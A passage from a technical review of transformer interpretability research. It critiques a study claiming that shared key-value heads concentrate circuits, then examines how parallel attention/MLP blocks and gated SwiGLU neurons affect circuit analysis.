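- Factual recall, on 493 facts with one-token answers, such as "The capital of France is". Venkatesh scores each model on the facts it knows, then again on the facts that every model in its family knows.

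For each task, Venkatesh ranks the heads, zeroes them one by one starting from the top, and counts how many it takes for the model to lose 80% of its performance. A low count is supposed to mean a compact circuit.

| Model | Query heads per KV head | IOI | Induction | Facts the family knows | Facts the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
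| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B are the pair matched in size. The ablation counts are 2 for Pythia and 1 for Qwen on IOI, 22 and 6 on induction, and 50 and 1 on the family's facts. Some entries need caution, because Pythia-160M can't do the induction task even with all its heads intact, and the paper gives one ablation in its table but eight in its text for Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts.

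In the two larger Qwen models, the head whose removal does the most damage on both IOI and facts is in layer 0, the first layer. Zeroing all of layer 0's attention cuts accuracy on facts by 97.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 92.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 36.4% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, in which factual recall comes to depend on a single bottleneck somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The paper also attributes the same figures to a single KV head in layer 0, so it is unclear how much of the layer must be removed to cause these drops.

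The argument from these numbers to the conclusion has four premises:

1. Qwen2.5 needs fewer ablations than Pythia before a task breaks.
2. One ablation removes a comparable amount in both families, so fewer ablations mean fewer parts.
3. The parts removed belong to the circuit for the task.
4. Shared keys and values cause the difference.

The measurements support premise 1, although the gap on facts depends heavily on the choice of facts. Pythia-6.9B needs 93 ablations on the family's facts and only 4 on its own facts. The other three premises have weaker support.

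### One ablation is a bigger cut in Qwen2.5

Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 KV heads. Venkatesh zeroes values, so ablating one KV head removes the output of the six query heads that share it, which is half the layer. In Pythia-1.4B, one ablation removes the output of only one of the layer's 16 heads.

Heads in a group share values, so zeroing the values of any one of them is the same intervention. The heads therefore tie in importance and are listed in numerical order. The five most important IOI heads are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, heads 1 to 5 of layer 0 in Qwen2.5-7B, and heads 0 to 4 of layer 23 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each run falls inside one group. Venkatesh interprets this pattern as the mechanism by which sharing concentrates circuits, but it would appear even if only one query head in the group mattered, or if all of them did unrelated jobs.

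Counting query heads reverses the IOI result, with six or seven in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia. That count isn't fair either, since some of the six may play no part in the task. Another measure is the share of the model's attention that has to be removed. For IOI it is 1 of 56 KV heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.8%) and 2 of 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B (0.5%). For induction it is up to 11% in Qwen2.5 and 6% in Pythia. Qwen2.5's share is smaller only for facts, at 1.8% against 13%, and that gap comes from layer 0.

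*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) studies individual query heads. It identifies retrieval heads, which copy a needed item from far back in the text, by hiding a random passphrase in a long passage and seeing which heads attend to it. Query heads that share keys and values form a group, with seven heads per group in Qwen2.5-7B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Groups with at least one retrieval head contain 2.1 on average in Qwen and 1.5 in Llama. So heads in the same group mostly do different things, and the group is a poor proxy for a functional unit.

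The retrieval circuits weren't smaller either. Bayram found 47 retrieval heads in Llama 3.1 8B, which shares keys and values, and 42 in Llama 2 7B, which doesn't. Silencing all 58 that a later run detected in Qwen2.5-7B, which also shares keys and values, lowered recall of the passphrase from 100% to 58%. Silencing 87 in OLMo-2 7B, which has separate keys and values, lowered it to zero. Silencing equal numbers of random heads had no effect in either model. These models also differ in their training, so the results don't show that sharing spreads circuits out, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that sharing concentrates them in one head.

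### What breaks at layer 0

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, disrupting the same KV head in layer 0 does the most damage to both IOI and factual recall. In Qwen2.5-7B, the attention heads whose disruption does the most damage to each task also share a KV head. Tracking who gave what to whom has little in common with recalling that Paris is the capital of France, except that both require the model to process the input text. The shared KV heads may therefore do this general processing.

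The first layer plausibly identifies the words in the input. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows from GPT-2's weights that its first attention layer attends to nearby and related tokens, which helps to assemble word fragments into words. If Qwen's first layer does something similar, zeroing half of it would give every later layer inputs unlike those in training, and the model would fail at almost any task.

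GPT-2 small shows the same symptom without any sharing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, zeroed each of its 144 heads one at a time on a copying task of the kind induction heads solve. Of the five most damaging heads, three were in layer 0 and one in layer 1. A head in layer 0 can't be an induction head, because it has no earlier previous-token head to read from. Huang then tested whether zeroing the five heads, compared with zeroing random heads, hurt copying more than it hurt an unrelated arithmetic task. The evidence that it did was weak (p = 0.078) and got weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). The ranking alone would have suggested a copying circuit concentrated in GPT-2's earliest layers.

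Venkatesh's own induction results also support this. In heatmaps that score heads by where they attend, the strong heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B cluster around layers 14 to 20, far from layer 0.

The IOI results are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-1.5B favours the right name by 1.37 logits before the ablation and the wrong name by 1.03 after it. The ablation may have caused the model to process the sentence incorrectly, or it may have disabled the IOI mechanism, leaving other heads that favour the repeated name unopposed.

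As a control, Venkatesh zeroes random heads from the middle layers, which causes no damage. This shows that zeroing is not harmful everywhere, but it leaves open whether layer 0 matters for this task in particular. The paper doesn't report how much the same ablation hurts prediction on ordinary text, which would be the obvious check. A random head from layer 0 would not be much help as a control, because Qwen2.5-1.5B has only one other KV head in that layer and same-layer random controls are unstable in the first two layers.

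Ablating heads can have a large effect even without zeroing them. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads of Llama 3.1 8B, which shares keys and values among heads. The five were chosen for their effect on school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 41% when their outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36% when they were replaced with averages, compared with about 6% for five random heads. The effect was therefore specific to the chosen heads, but ablating them did not eliminate the model's ability to solve the problems.

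The claim that Qwen circuits are more stable has a simpler problem. Venkatesh finds the same top heads in Qwen whether the test uses the facts a model knows or only those its whole family knows, while the top heads in the two larger Pythia models change. But the 230 facts that all the Qwen models know make up 70% to 86% of what each one knows, so the two tests used mostly the same facts. Pythia's common set has 84 facts, a third of what Pythia-1.4B knows and a quarter of what Pythia-6.9B knows. Pythia-160M, whose two sets are almost the same, scored 135 both times.

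### Two families that differ in much else

Venkatesh concedes that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and says that only matched models could isolate the effect of sharing. The prompts also differ, with Pythia given a sentence to complete and Qwen a question to answer. Even the facts called "shared" at matched size differ between the families, since each has its own set.

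Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each block, while Qwen2.5 runs them in sequence, so ablating the first attention layer also changes the first MLP's input in Qwen2.5 but not in Pythia.

Models can also differ widely for no known architectural reason. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, and removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit the models get from repeated text. With that much variation, comparing two model families is not enough to attribute a difference between them to one design choice.

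S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) make a similar claim about latent attention in *Through the Bottleneck*. They trained a model of 114 million parameters and found all five of its induction heads in one layer, which they attribute to the latent that all heads share. Again, they trained no matching model with ordinary attention, and they describe the result as an initial data point.

### The experiment that would settle it

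Most of the models needed for a proper test already exist. For *Periodic Weak Spots*, Zhu, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models from scratch to study how compressing the KV cache affects retrieval. The models follow the design of Qwen3-0.6B, which has 16 query heads per layer, and the uncompressed baselines differ only in having one, four or eight KV heads per layer. The researchers also knocked out KV heads one at a time, replacing the outputs of the attached query heads with their averages over other prompts. One knockout covers 16 query heads in the first baseline, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, so the unit problem arises even within this one study. They did not compare circuit sizes across the baselines, and they had no baseline with 16 KV heads per layer, which would mean no sharing.

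Someone would have to add that model, train each version from several random starts, and give them all the same prompts. Sharing also removes parameters, so it would be worth training a second set with wider MLPs to replace them.

The ablations should then be the same size in every model. One run would remove the output of one query head at a time. Another would remove blocks of, say, four neighbouring query heads, whether or not they share a KV head. Both runs should follow Huang's precautions by selecting heads on one half of the data, measuring on the other half, and using a continuous score such as log-probability. Each ablation also needs a test on ordinary text.

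If sharing keys and values concentrates circuits, the models that share them should break after fewer single-head ablations than the one that doesn't. If this gap appears only when counting KV heads, Venkatesh's result reflects the size of the ablation rather than circuit concentration.

A rough version of this test needs no training. Zeroing 8 of the 16 heads in a layer of Pythia-1.4B removes half of the layer's attention heads, as does zeroing one KV head in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the most damaging of these ablations in Pythia breaks IOI or factual recall on its own, much of the reported difference in circuit size disappears.

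### Working with shared heads

Other researchers have used shared keys and values without making claims about circuit size. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied three models that take images and text. The image comes before the text and tokens attend only backwards, so the keys and values at image positions contain only visual information, and every later text token can attend to them.

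Sharing keys and values made this record small enough to examine in full. Each layer of LLaVA-OneVision 7B has 28 query heads but only 4 KV heads, so across its 28 layers there are 112 sets of keys and values to inspect instead of 784. Liu and colleagues say that this "greatly simplifies" the analysis. They tested the values on six visual tasks, such as outlining an object or matching points between two photographs. On all six, the best values outperformed the visual input to the language model.

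Liu and colleagues also found keys that barely change from one image to the next. Blocking the text from attending to these keys in the last ten layers raised the model's score on a test for hallucinated objects from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking the same number of other keys in those layers didn't help (77.4), and blocking a random mix gave 78.6. In the first eight layers, blocking the unchanging keys cut the score to 65.1. This is another case of early layers mattering to everything, and they suggest that the early keys gather context common to all inputs.

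The KV head is a suitable unit for studying what the model stores. It is much less suitable for studying which query heads use that information, because blocking one set of keys affects all seven query heads that share it. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) avoids this problem by patching the keys for only one query head. Weight edits are harder to limit to one head, since any change to a key matrix affects the whole group. *Weight Patching* (2026), which swaps weights between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, reports that isolating one head is more direct in Llama 2 13B than in the Llama 3 models for this reason.

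*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) traces how Qwen3-1.7B chooses between "them" and "her". Given "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", a model tends to continue with "them", but if "sister" is replaced with "bike", "her" is more natural. The paper patches activations from the bike sentences into the sister sentences and finds three kinds of head behind the choice. A head in layer 13 links pronouns to the people they refer to. Heads in layers 15 to 21, chiefly head 9 of layer 17, pick out the phrase that forms a group. Heads 12 and 13 of layer 23 attend to the relevant people and determine the pronoun.

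Patching the queries of the layer 23 heads made no difference, but patching their keys and values at "sister" sharply lowered the probability of "them". So the information arrives through the keys and values, which heads share. Qwen3-1.7B has two query heads per KV head, and if the numbering starts from zero, heads 12 and 13 are a pair. Their attention patterns still differ, since head 13 also links "and" to "Mary". Dang and colleagues first patched KV heads to find the ones that matter, then inspected the attention patterns of the attached query heads. This is quick with two query heads to inspect per KV head, but there would be seven in Qwen2.5-7B.

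They found the same kinds of head in GPT2-medium, whose heads don't share keys and values. Theirs is the only one of these studies to trace the same circuit with and without sharing, and the circuit had the same layout in both cases. They studied what each head does and didn't look for a minimal set of heads, so they have no count to compare with Venkatesh's.

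## Blocks that run attention and MLP in parallel

Pythia, one of the two families in Venkatesh's comparison, breaks the third assumption, that an MLP reads what attention has just written in the same layer. Write $A(x)$ for the summed output of a layer's heads and $m$ for its MLP. GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma use the sequential block, and Pythia uses a parallel block:

$$\text{sequential:}\quad x^{\text{new}} = x + A(x) + m\big(x + A(x)\big)$$

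$$\text{parallel:}\quad x^{\text{new}} = x + A(x) + m(x)$$

The two differ only in the MLP's input, which in the parallel block is the same vector that attention reads.

### Where the design came from

Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki introduced the parallel block in 2021 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B and Google's PaLM used it in 2022, as did Pythia in 2023.

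Developers run attention and MLP in parallel to speed up training. When a large model is split across many chips, the chips must combine their partial results over the network for each addition to the residual stream. A sequential block needs two such exchanges per layer in the forward pass. A parallel block needs one, because each chip first adds its share of the attention and MLP outputs locally. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black et al., 2022) reports that this raised training throughput by 15% in the codebase behind GPT-J, with comparable loss curves early in training.

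GPT-NeoX-20B differs from GPT-J because of a coding oversight. GPT-J normalises the stream once and passes the result to both attention and MLP, whereas the GPT-NeoX code applied two separate normalisations:

$$x + A(\text{LN}_1(x)) + m(\text{LN}_2(x))$$

Black and colleagues noticed too late to restart training that they had given attention and the MLP separate normalisations. Their later experiments on small models found no difference in performance. The mistake also matters little for circuit analysis, since both normalisations divide the same vector by the same standard deviation. They differ only in learned scales and offsets, which an analyst can fold into the next weight matrix. In a sequential block, the MLP's normalisation receives a different vector from attention's and divides by a different number, so it is harder to compare what attention and the MLP read.

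Black and colleagues and the PaLM team both said that the parallel design hurts models with fewer than 6 billion parameters. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used it anyway at all eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because they wanted one architecture throughout. They expected the small models to suffer, but those models performed as well as Meta's sequential OPT models of the same size.

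The parallel block remains a minority choice. TransformerLens lists GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere, CodeGen and some Falcon models as parallel.

### Counting the paths

An analyst can extend path expansion through the MLP, one input at a time, by freezing the function $g$ as well as the attention patterns. The analyst runs the model once, records the ratio of each neuron's output to its input at each position, and then replaces $g$ with multiplication by that ratio. If the normalisation scales are also frozen, every layer becomes a linear map (plus constants, which are ignored here), and the frozen model gives the same output as the real one on that text. The ratios would be different on any other text.

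Now let $A$ and $M$ stand for the frozen attention layer and the frozen MLP. One layer multiplies the stream by

$$\text{sequential:}\quad (I + M)(I + A) = I + A + M + MA$$

$$\text{parallel:}\quad I + A + M$$

Information can take four routes through a sequential layer: skip the layer, go through attention, go through the MLP, or go through attention and then the MLP. A parallel layer doesn't have the last route. Over $L$ layers, this gives $4^L$ paths for sequential layers and $3^L$ for parallel ones.

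Splitting attention into $H$ heads widens the gap. In a sequential block, each head's output can skip the same layer's MLP or pass through it, which gives $2H + 2$ routes per layer, compared with $H + 2$ in a parallel block. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 12 heads, so the counts in this table apply to real models.

| | Sequential | Parallel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes per layer, attention as one unit | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
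| Paths through 12 layers | 16,777,216 | 531,441 | 32 |
| Routes per layer, 12 separate heads | 26 | 14 | 1.9 |
| Paths through 12 layers | $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ | $5.7 \times 10^{13}$ | about 1,700 |

These ratios make the change look bigger than it is. Even $5.7 \times 10^{13}$ paths are too many to list, and circuit studies mostly test links between pairs of components. GPT-2 small has 11,298 possible direct links from one head or MLP to a later one. A parallel version would lose the 144 links that connect a head to the MLP in its own layer, or 1.3% of the total. The path count falls much more because each lost link is part of a very large number of paths.

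### What changes for the analyst

In GPT-2, an experimenter can patch the residual stream before attention, between attention and MLP, or after the MLP. A parallel block has no state between attention and MLP, and TransformerLens omits the hook for it. One could compute $x + A(x)$ separately, but no component takes it as input, so overwriting it would have no effect on the output.

However, the remaining experiments are easier to interpret. Patching a head's output in Pythia doesn't affect the MLP in the same layer, so the residual stream leaving the layer changes by exactly the amount that the patch changed the head's output. Isolating that direct effect in GPT-2 requires path patching.

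Some computations also take more layers in a parallel model, because an MLP can't read the output of attention in its own layer. For an MLP to recognise "New York" at the token "York", attention must first bring information about "New" to that position. A sequential model can do both steps in layer 1, but in a parallel model the MLP can't use the information before layer 2. Two rounds of attention followed by an MLP take two sequential layers or four parallel ones. In general, the longest chain of components through $L$ layers has $2L$ steps in a sequential model and $L$ in a parallel one. The longest chain has 96 steps in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 sequential layers, and 28 in GPT-J, which has 28 parallel layers.

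Circuits made only of attention heads need no extra layers when attention and the MLP run in parallel. An induction head must be in a later layer than its previous-token head whether the block is parallel or sequential. Redwood Research reliably found this arrangement in two-layer attention-only models, in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published alongside their own results.

The first MLP benefits most from the parallel layout. Its input in a parallel model is the raw embedding of the current token. Pythia and GPT-J encode positions by rotating queries and keys, so no position vector enters the stream. The first MLP's output therefore depends on the current token and nothing else, and this remains true with normalisation included. An analyst can run every vocabulary entry through it once and store the results in a table of about 50,000 rows:

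$$\widetilde{W}_E\, t = W_E\, t + m_1(W_E\, t)$$

After layer 1, the residual stream at each position is exactly its token's entry in the table $\widetilde{W}_E$ plus the outputs of the first layer's heads. Replacing $W_E$ with $\widetilde{W}_E$ in the QK and OV tables of the second layer's heads gives the part of their behaviour that doesn't depend on first-layer attention.

In GPT-2, the first MLP also receives a position vector and the output of twelve heads, so the same table is only an approximation. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee et al., 2024) describes the first layer in general as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. This is exactly true of Pythia's first MLP, but not of GPT-2's first MLP or the first attention layer of either model.

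### Cutting the link in trained models

How much do sequential models use the link that parallel models lack? Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, tested this by converting layers of trained sequential models to the parallel form without retraining. The MLP in a converted layer reads the stream as it was before attention. To first order, this changes the MLP's output by

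$$m(x + A(x)) - m(x) \approx Dm(x)\,A(x)$$

where $Dm(x)$ is the matrix of the MLP's derivatives at $x$. This is the $MA$ term of the path expansion, with derivatives in place of the recorded ratios.

They scored each layer by the size of this change relative to the size of the MLP's output, then converted layers in order of score. In GPT-2-large, converting the 18 least sensitive of its 36 layers raised the loss by 0.02, while converting four of the most sensitive raised it by 0.29. In Mistral 7B, a sequential model with gated MLPs, converting eight insensitive layers raised the loss by 0.009, and converting four sensitive ones raised it by 0.71.

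So the same-layer link matters a great deal in a few layers and very little in many others. An analyst of a sequential model could compute the same score to find the layers where the state between attention and MLP is worth examining. The damage measures how much these models rely on the link, but a model trained without it might still perform well.

Sonkar and Baraniuk (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers*, switched BERT-large and RoBERTa-large to parallel blocks and continued training them for 72 hours. Both are 24-layer models that build representations of text rather than generate it. Averaged over six language-understanding tasks, BERT scored 89.5 in parallel form and 89.6 in sequential form. RoBERTa scored 92.2 in parallel form and 92.8 in sequential form, though its parallel version had trained on 20 GB of text and the original on 160 GB.

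Their explanation is that attention changes the stream too little to have much effect on the MLP's output. They plotted the norms of attention's output and the stream in every layer of RoBERTa-large, and attention's output was much smaller throughout. If $A(x)$ is small relative to $x$, then $x$ and $x + A(x)$ are close, and the MLP should give similar outputs for both.

The measurement is useful, but a vector's length is a poor proxy for its influence, because a neuron responds to its input along one direction and a short vector in that direction can still change the neuron's activation. The sensitive layers of GPT-2-large and Mistral show that the difference between $x$ and $x + A(x)$ can matter a lot. BERT and RoBERTa also normalise after each addition instead of before each attention or MLP layer. The parallel versions of both started from sequential weights and may have kept most of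 the structure learned under the sequential layout, so their scores are weak evidence about which circuits a parallel model would learn from scratch.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues instead compared model families, deleting single layers or swapping adjacent ones in Pythia, GPT-2, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models. Without retraining, the most likely next token stayed the same for 72% to 95% of predictions. Swapping middle layers did less damage than deleting them, while intervening on the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

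If attention counts as one unit, deleting a layer removes three quarters of all paths from a sequential model and two thirds from a parallel one. Most predictions stay the same in both cases, so most paths evidently contribute little or duplicate others. This is another reason not to give much weight to the ratio between $4^L$ and $3^L$.

Lad and colleagues did find some differences between the families when they compared Pythia 1.4B with GPT-2 XL, which has about as many parameters. In the second half of Pythia, moving an attention layer by one place changes its output more the deeper the layer is. In GPT-2 XL, the deeper an attention layer is, the less its output depends on its position, and neighbouring layers have similar outputs. Swapping the last two layers also severely disrupted the predictions of some models, while GPT-2 largely kept its own.

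Lad and colleagues say that they did not isolate the causes of this difference, but they favour two explanations other than the parallel block. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia 1.4B has 24, so each GPT-2 layer can make a smaller change, and GPT-2 was trained with dropout.

Lad and colleagues' data allow a better test of the parallel layout's effect than they realised, because they list Phi as sequential. Microsoft's description of phi-1, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Textbooks Are All You Need*, puts attention and MLP in parallel, and TransformerLens classes Phi the same way. The five model families therefore include two parallel ones, Pythia and Phi, and they behave differently. When Lad and colleagues decoded the residual stream after each layer into a next-token prediction, the newer Phi models approached their final answer steeply and smoothly, as GPT-2 did, and Pythia did not. The best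 Phi models also had three to seven times Pythia's density of neurons that promote or suppress particular next tokens. If the parallel layout caused Pythia's peculiarities, Phi should share them, so these differences are evidence against that explanation.

### Factual recall in GPT-J

The most detailed comparison is of how models recall facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing on GPT-2 XL in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", add noise to the subject's token embeddings so that the model loses the answer, and then restore one internal state at a time to its original value. The more restoring a state raises the probability of "Seattle", the more the answer depends on that state.

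Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring ten consecutive MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring ten consecutive attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

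The same pattern appears in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, which both use parallel blocks. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) repeated the averaged traces on GPT-J and on Llama 2 7B, which is sequential, and both sets of traces resembled those from GPT-2 XL. The broad account of recall therefore doesn't depend on whether the blocks are parallel or sequential.

Attention in the first few layers, at the last token of the subject, matters more in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that the parallel models have fewer layers and so must assemble the subject's name quickly. That is plausible for GPT-J, which has 28 layers, but GPT-NeoX has 44, nearly as many as GPT-2 XL. The difference might instead come from the parallel block, where an MLP can only use a name that attention finished assembling in an earlier layer. The traces can't distinguish between these explanations, because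 the models also differ in size, training data and position encoding.

The one-layer delay does not push the lookup later overall. To edit a single fact, the group rewrites the MLP in layer 18 of 48 in GPT-2 XL but in layer 5 of 28 in GPT-J, which is much earlier relative to the model's depth. Some other factor affects the lookup's position more than the delay does.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) then looked at GPT-J more closely in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They repeated the tracing with either the attention or the MLP outputs at the subject's last token frozen at their noisy values. Freezing the MLPs removed much of the effect of restoring early states, with the largest drop in layers 3 to 8, while freezing attention did not change the results. After they edited the MLPs in those layers to insert 10,000 facts at once, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the prompts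 and 89.7% of paraphrases. Editing late MLPs worked considerably worse. The MLP lookup found in a sequential model thus held up in a parallel one under a much harder test than comparing heatmaps.

### How much assumption 3 matters

Assumption 3 still holds for most current open models, and it is probably the easiest on the list to give up. With parallel blocks, the framework loses almost nothing. The expansion has one fewer kind of term and the first MLP becomes an exact lookup table, but there is one fewer place to patch.

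It is unknown whether training with the parallel layout leads a model to learn different circuits. A clean test would compare two text-generating models trained from scratch on the same data and differing only in the block. Without such a pair, Pythia is better compared with OPT than with GPT-2. Pythia and OPT were trained on the same number of tokens, and Biderman and colleagues list models of matching size, such as Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B. Data and position encoding would still differ, but depth would be the same, which removes the main alternative explanation for what Lad and colleagues found.

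## Gated MLP layers and what their weights reveal

Unlike Pythia, which moves the MLP but keeps GPT-2's type of neuron, Llama, Qwen and Gemma leave the MLP after attention and change the neuron. This breaks the fourth assumption, that an analyst can use one vector to tell what a neuron responds to.

### The neuron in GPT-2

A GPT-2 neuron has a threshold as well as a reading direction and a writing direction. Neuron $n$ of a layer has the activation $\text{GELU}(w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot x + b_n)$. GELU is close to zero for clearly negative inputs and leaves clearly positive ones almost unchanged, so the neuron adds little to the stream until $x$ has a large enough component along $w_n^{\text{in}}$. The bias $b_n$ sets this threshold. Above it, the neuron adds more of $w_n^{\text{out}}$ as that component grows.

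*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed a popular interpretation of such neurons. The reading direction is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and the writing direction is a value that represents which tokens tend to follow that pattern. The activation, which is never negative in this account, determines how much of the value to add. An analyst can collect the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, see what they have in common, and multiply $w_n^{\text{out}}$ by $W_U$ to see which tokens the neuron promotes.

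### Two readings, multiplied

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested MLPs whose neurons take two readings of the stream and multiply them. The variant called SwiGLU is

$$m(x) = \sum_n \text{Swish}\left(w_n^{\text{gate}} \cdot x\right)\left(w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot x\right) w_n^{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(a) = a\,\sigma(a)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Swish has nearly the same shape as GELU, and Gemma's variant, GEGLU, uses GELU in its place. The extra reading needs a third weight matrix, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third (from 3,072 to 2,048 per layer) to keep the parameter count the same.

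In a model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers that fills in missing text, the error on held-out text (log-perplexity) was 1.677 with ReLU neurons and 1.679 with GELU neurons. It fell to 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. This improvement is larger than the variation between repeated shorter runs of the same design, which was about 0.003 to 0.010. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

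*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that now use SwiGLU. A few current designs don't use gating. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 squares the output of a ReLU, so each neuron has a single reading direction and assumption 4 still holds. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU on models of up to 30 billion parameters and found that SwiGLU's training loss was up to 1% lower, a difference that could be equivalent to a fifth to a quarter of the pretraining time.

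If $w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot x$ were constant, a gated neuron would behave like an ordinary GPT-2 neuron, because only its gate would vary with the input. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) shows that adding a bias to $w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot x$ would make this possible, with an error of about 0.01. But Llama's MLPs have no biases, and without one $w_n^{\text{in}} \cdot x$ changes sign whenever $x$ does, so it can't be a nonzero constant. The paper proves that no single SwiGLU neuron without biases exactly reproduces a GELU neuron. A circuit that GPT-2 implements with one neuron may therefore need several in Llama.

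### Which way a gated neuron pushes

Write $a = w^{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $b = w^{\text{in}} \cdot x$. The sign of the activation depends on both.

| Gate reading $a$ | Other reading $b$ | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 | adds $w^{\text{out}}$ |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 | subtracts $w^{\text{out}}$ |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 | subtracts a little |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 | adds a little |
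| −6 | 3 or −3 | about ∓0.04 | almost none |

The rows with $a = -1$ exist because Swish dips below zero for slightly negative inputs, to about −0.28 at its lowest. GPT-2's GELU also dips, but this only produces a small negative activation. In a gated neuron, $b$ multiplies the dip, so a large $b$ can produce a large activation.

So the same neuron can promote a word in one text and suppress it in another, and knowing that the stream contains $w^{\text{in}}$ isn't enough to tell which. Analysts need to collect the texts with the lowest activations as well as the highest to see both effects. A label such as "this neuron promotes X" also needs a sign, which is partly arbitrary because negating both $w^{\text{in}}$ and $w^{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

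### Classifying neurons by their weights

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) study how a neuron's writing direction relates to its two reading directions. They compute the cosines between the three vectors, treat an absolute cosine above 0.5 as a clear relation, and sort every neuron into one of six classes. Below, a neuron's "topic" means the direction it writes along.

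| Class | $w^{\text{out}}$ compared with $w^{\text{in}}$ | $w^{\text{out}}$ compared with $w^{\text{gate}}$ | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | aligned | finds its topic in the stream and adds more of it |
| Depletion | opposite direction | aligned | finds its topic in the stream and removes some |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | unrelated | strengthens a lean for or against its topic, if the gate's condition holds |
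| Conditional depletion | opposite direction | unrelated | weakens such a lean, if the gate's condition holds |
| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned | finds its topic, then adds or removes it depending on the other reading |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | writes something different from both readings |

They applied this to 12 models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 up to half do. Over 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Chance would align far fewer neurons' read and write directions, because two random vectors in a stream of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In the last few layers, the balance shifts towards depletion. All 12 models follow this broad pattern, although their first layers differ a lot.

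The two reading directions of most neurons are close to perpendicular, but Gerstner and Schütze found many cases in which both readings still check for the same thing. They call this double checking. In their geometric example, $w^{\text{gate}} = (1, 0)$ and $w^{\text{in}} = (0, 1)$ are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of about 0.7 with $(1, 1)$. A neuron that needs both readings to be positive fires positively on a quarter of the plane, while a neuron with a single reading direction and no bias would fire on half of it. For example, a neuron in layer 28 of OLMo 7B promotes "well" when both readings indicate that "well" is already a likely next word. The strongest case in their sample was the "Oh" of "Oh, well".

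A neuron in layer 31 of the same model shows why the dip in Swish matters. It usually removes "again" from the prediction. After "once", where "again" is plausible, the gate reading is slightly negative and the other reading is positive. The activation is therefore negative, and the neuron adds "again" instead. Earlier work mostly treated GELU and Swish as smoothed versions of ReLU, which would miss this behaviour.

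Earlier researchers found depletion neurons mostly in GPT-2's early layers, the reverse of the pattern in the 12 gated models. This is good evidence that findings about individual GPT-2 neurons don't carry over to gated models, though gating isn't the only difference between the models. The other evidence is thin, because Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies for being easy to interpret, took all of them from the last few layers, and ran no ablations. They suggest that the conditional enrichment neurons enrich the description of a subject before attention retrieves a fact about it, but have not tested this.

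### Dropping the gate's nonlinearity

Shazeer also tested a layer with no nonlinear function at all, called the bilinear layer:

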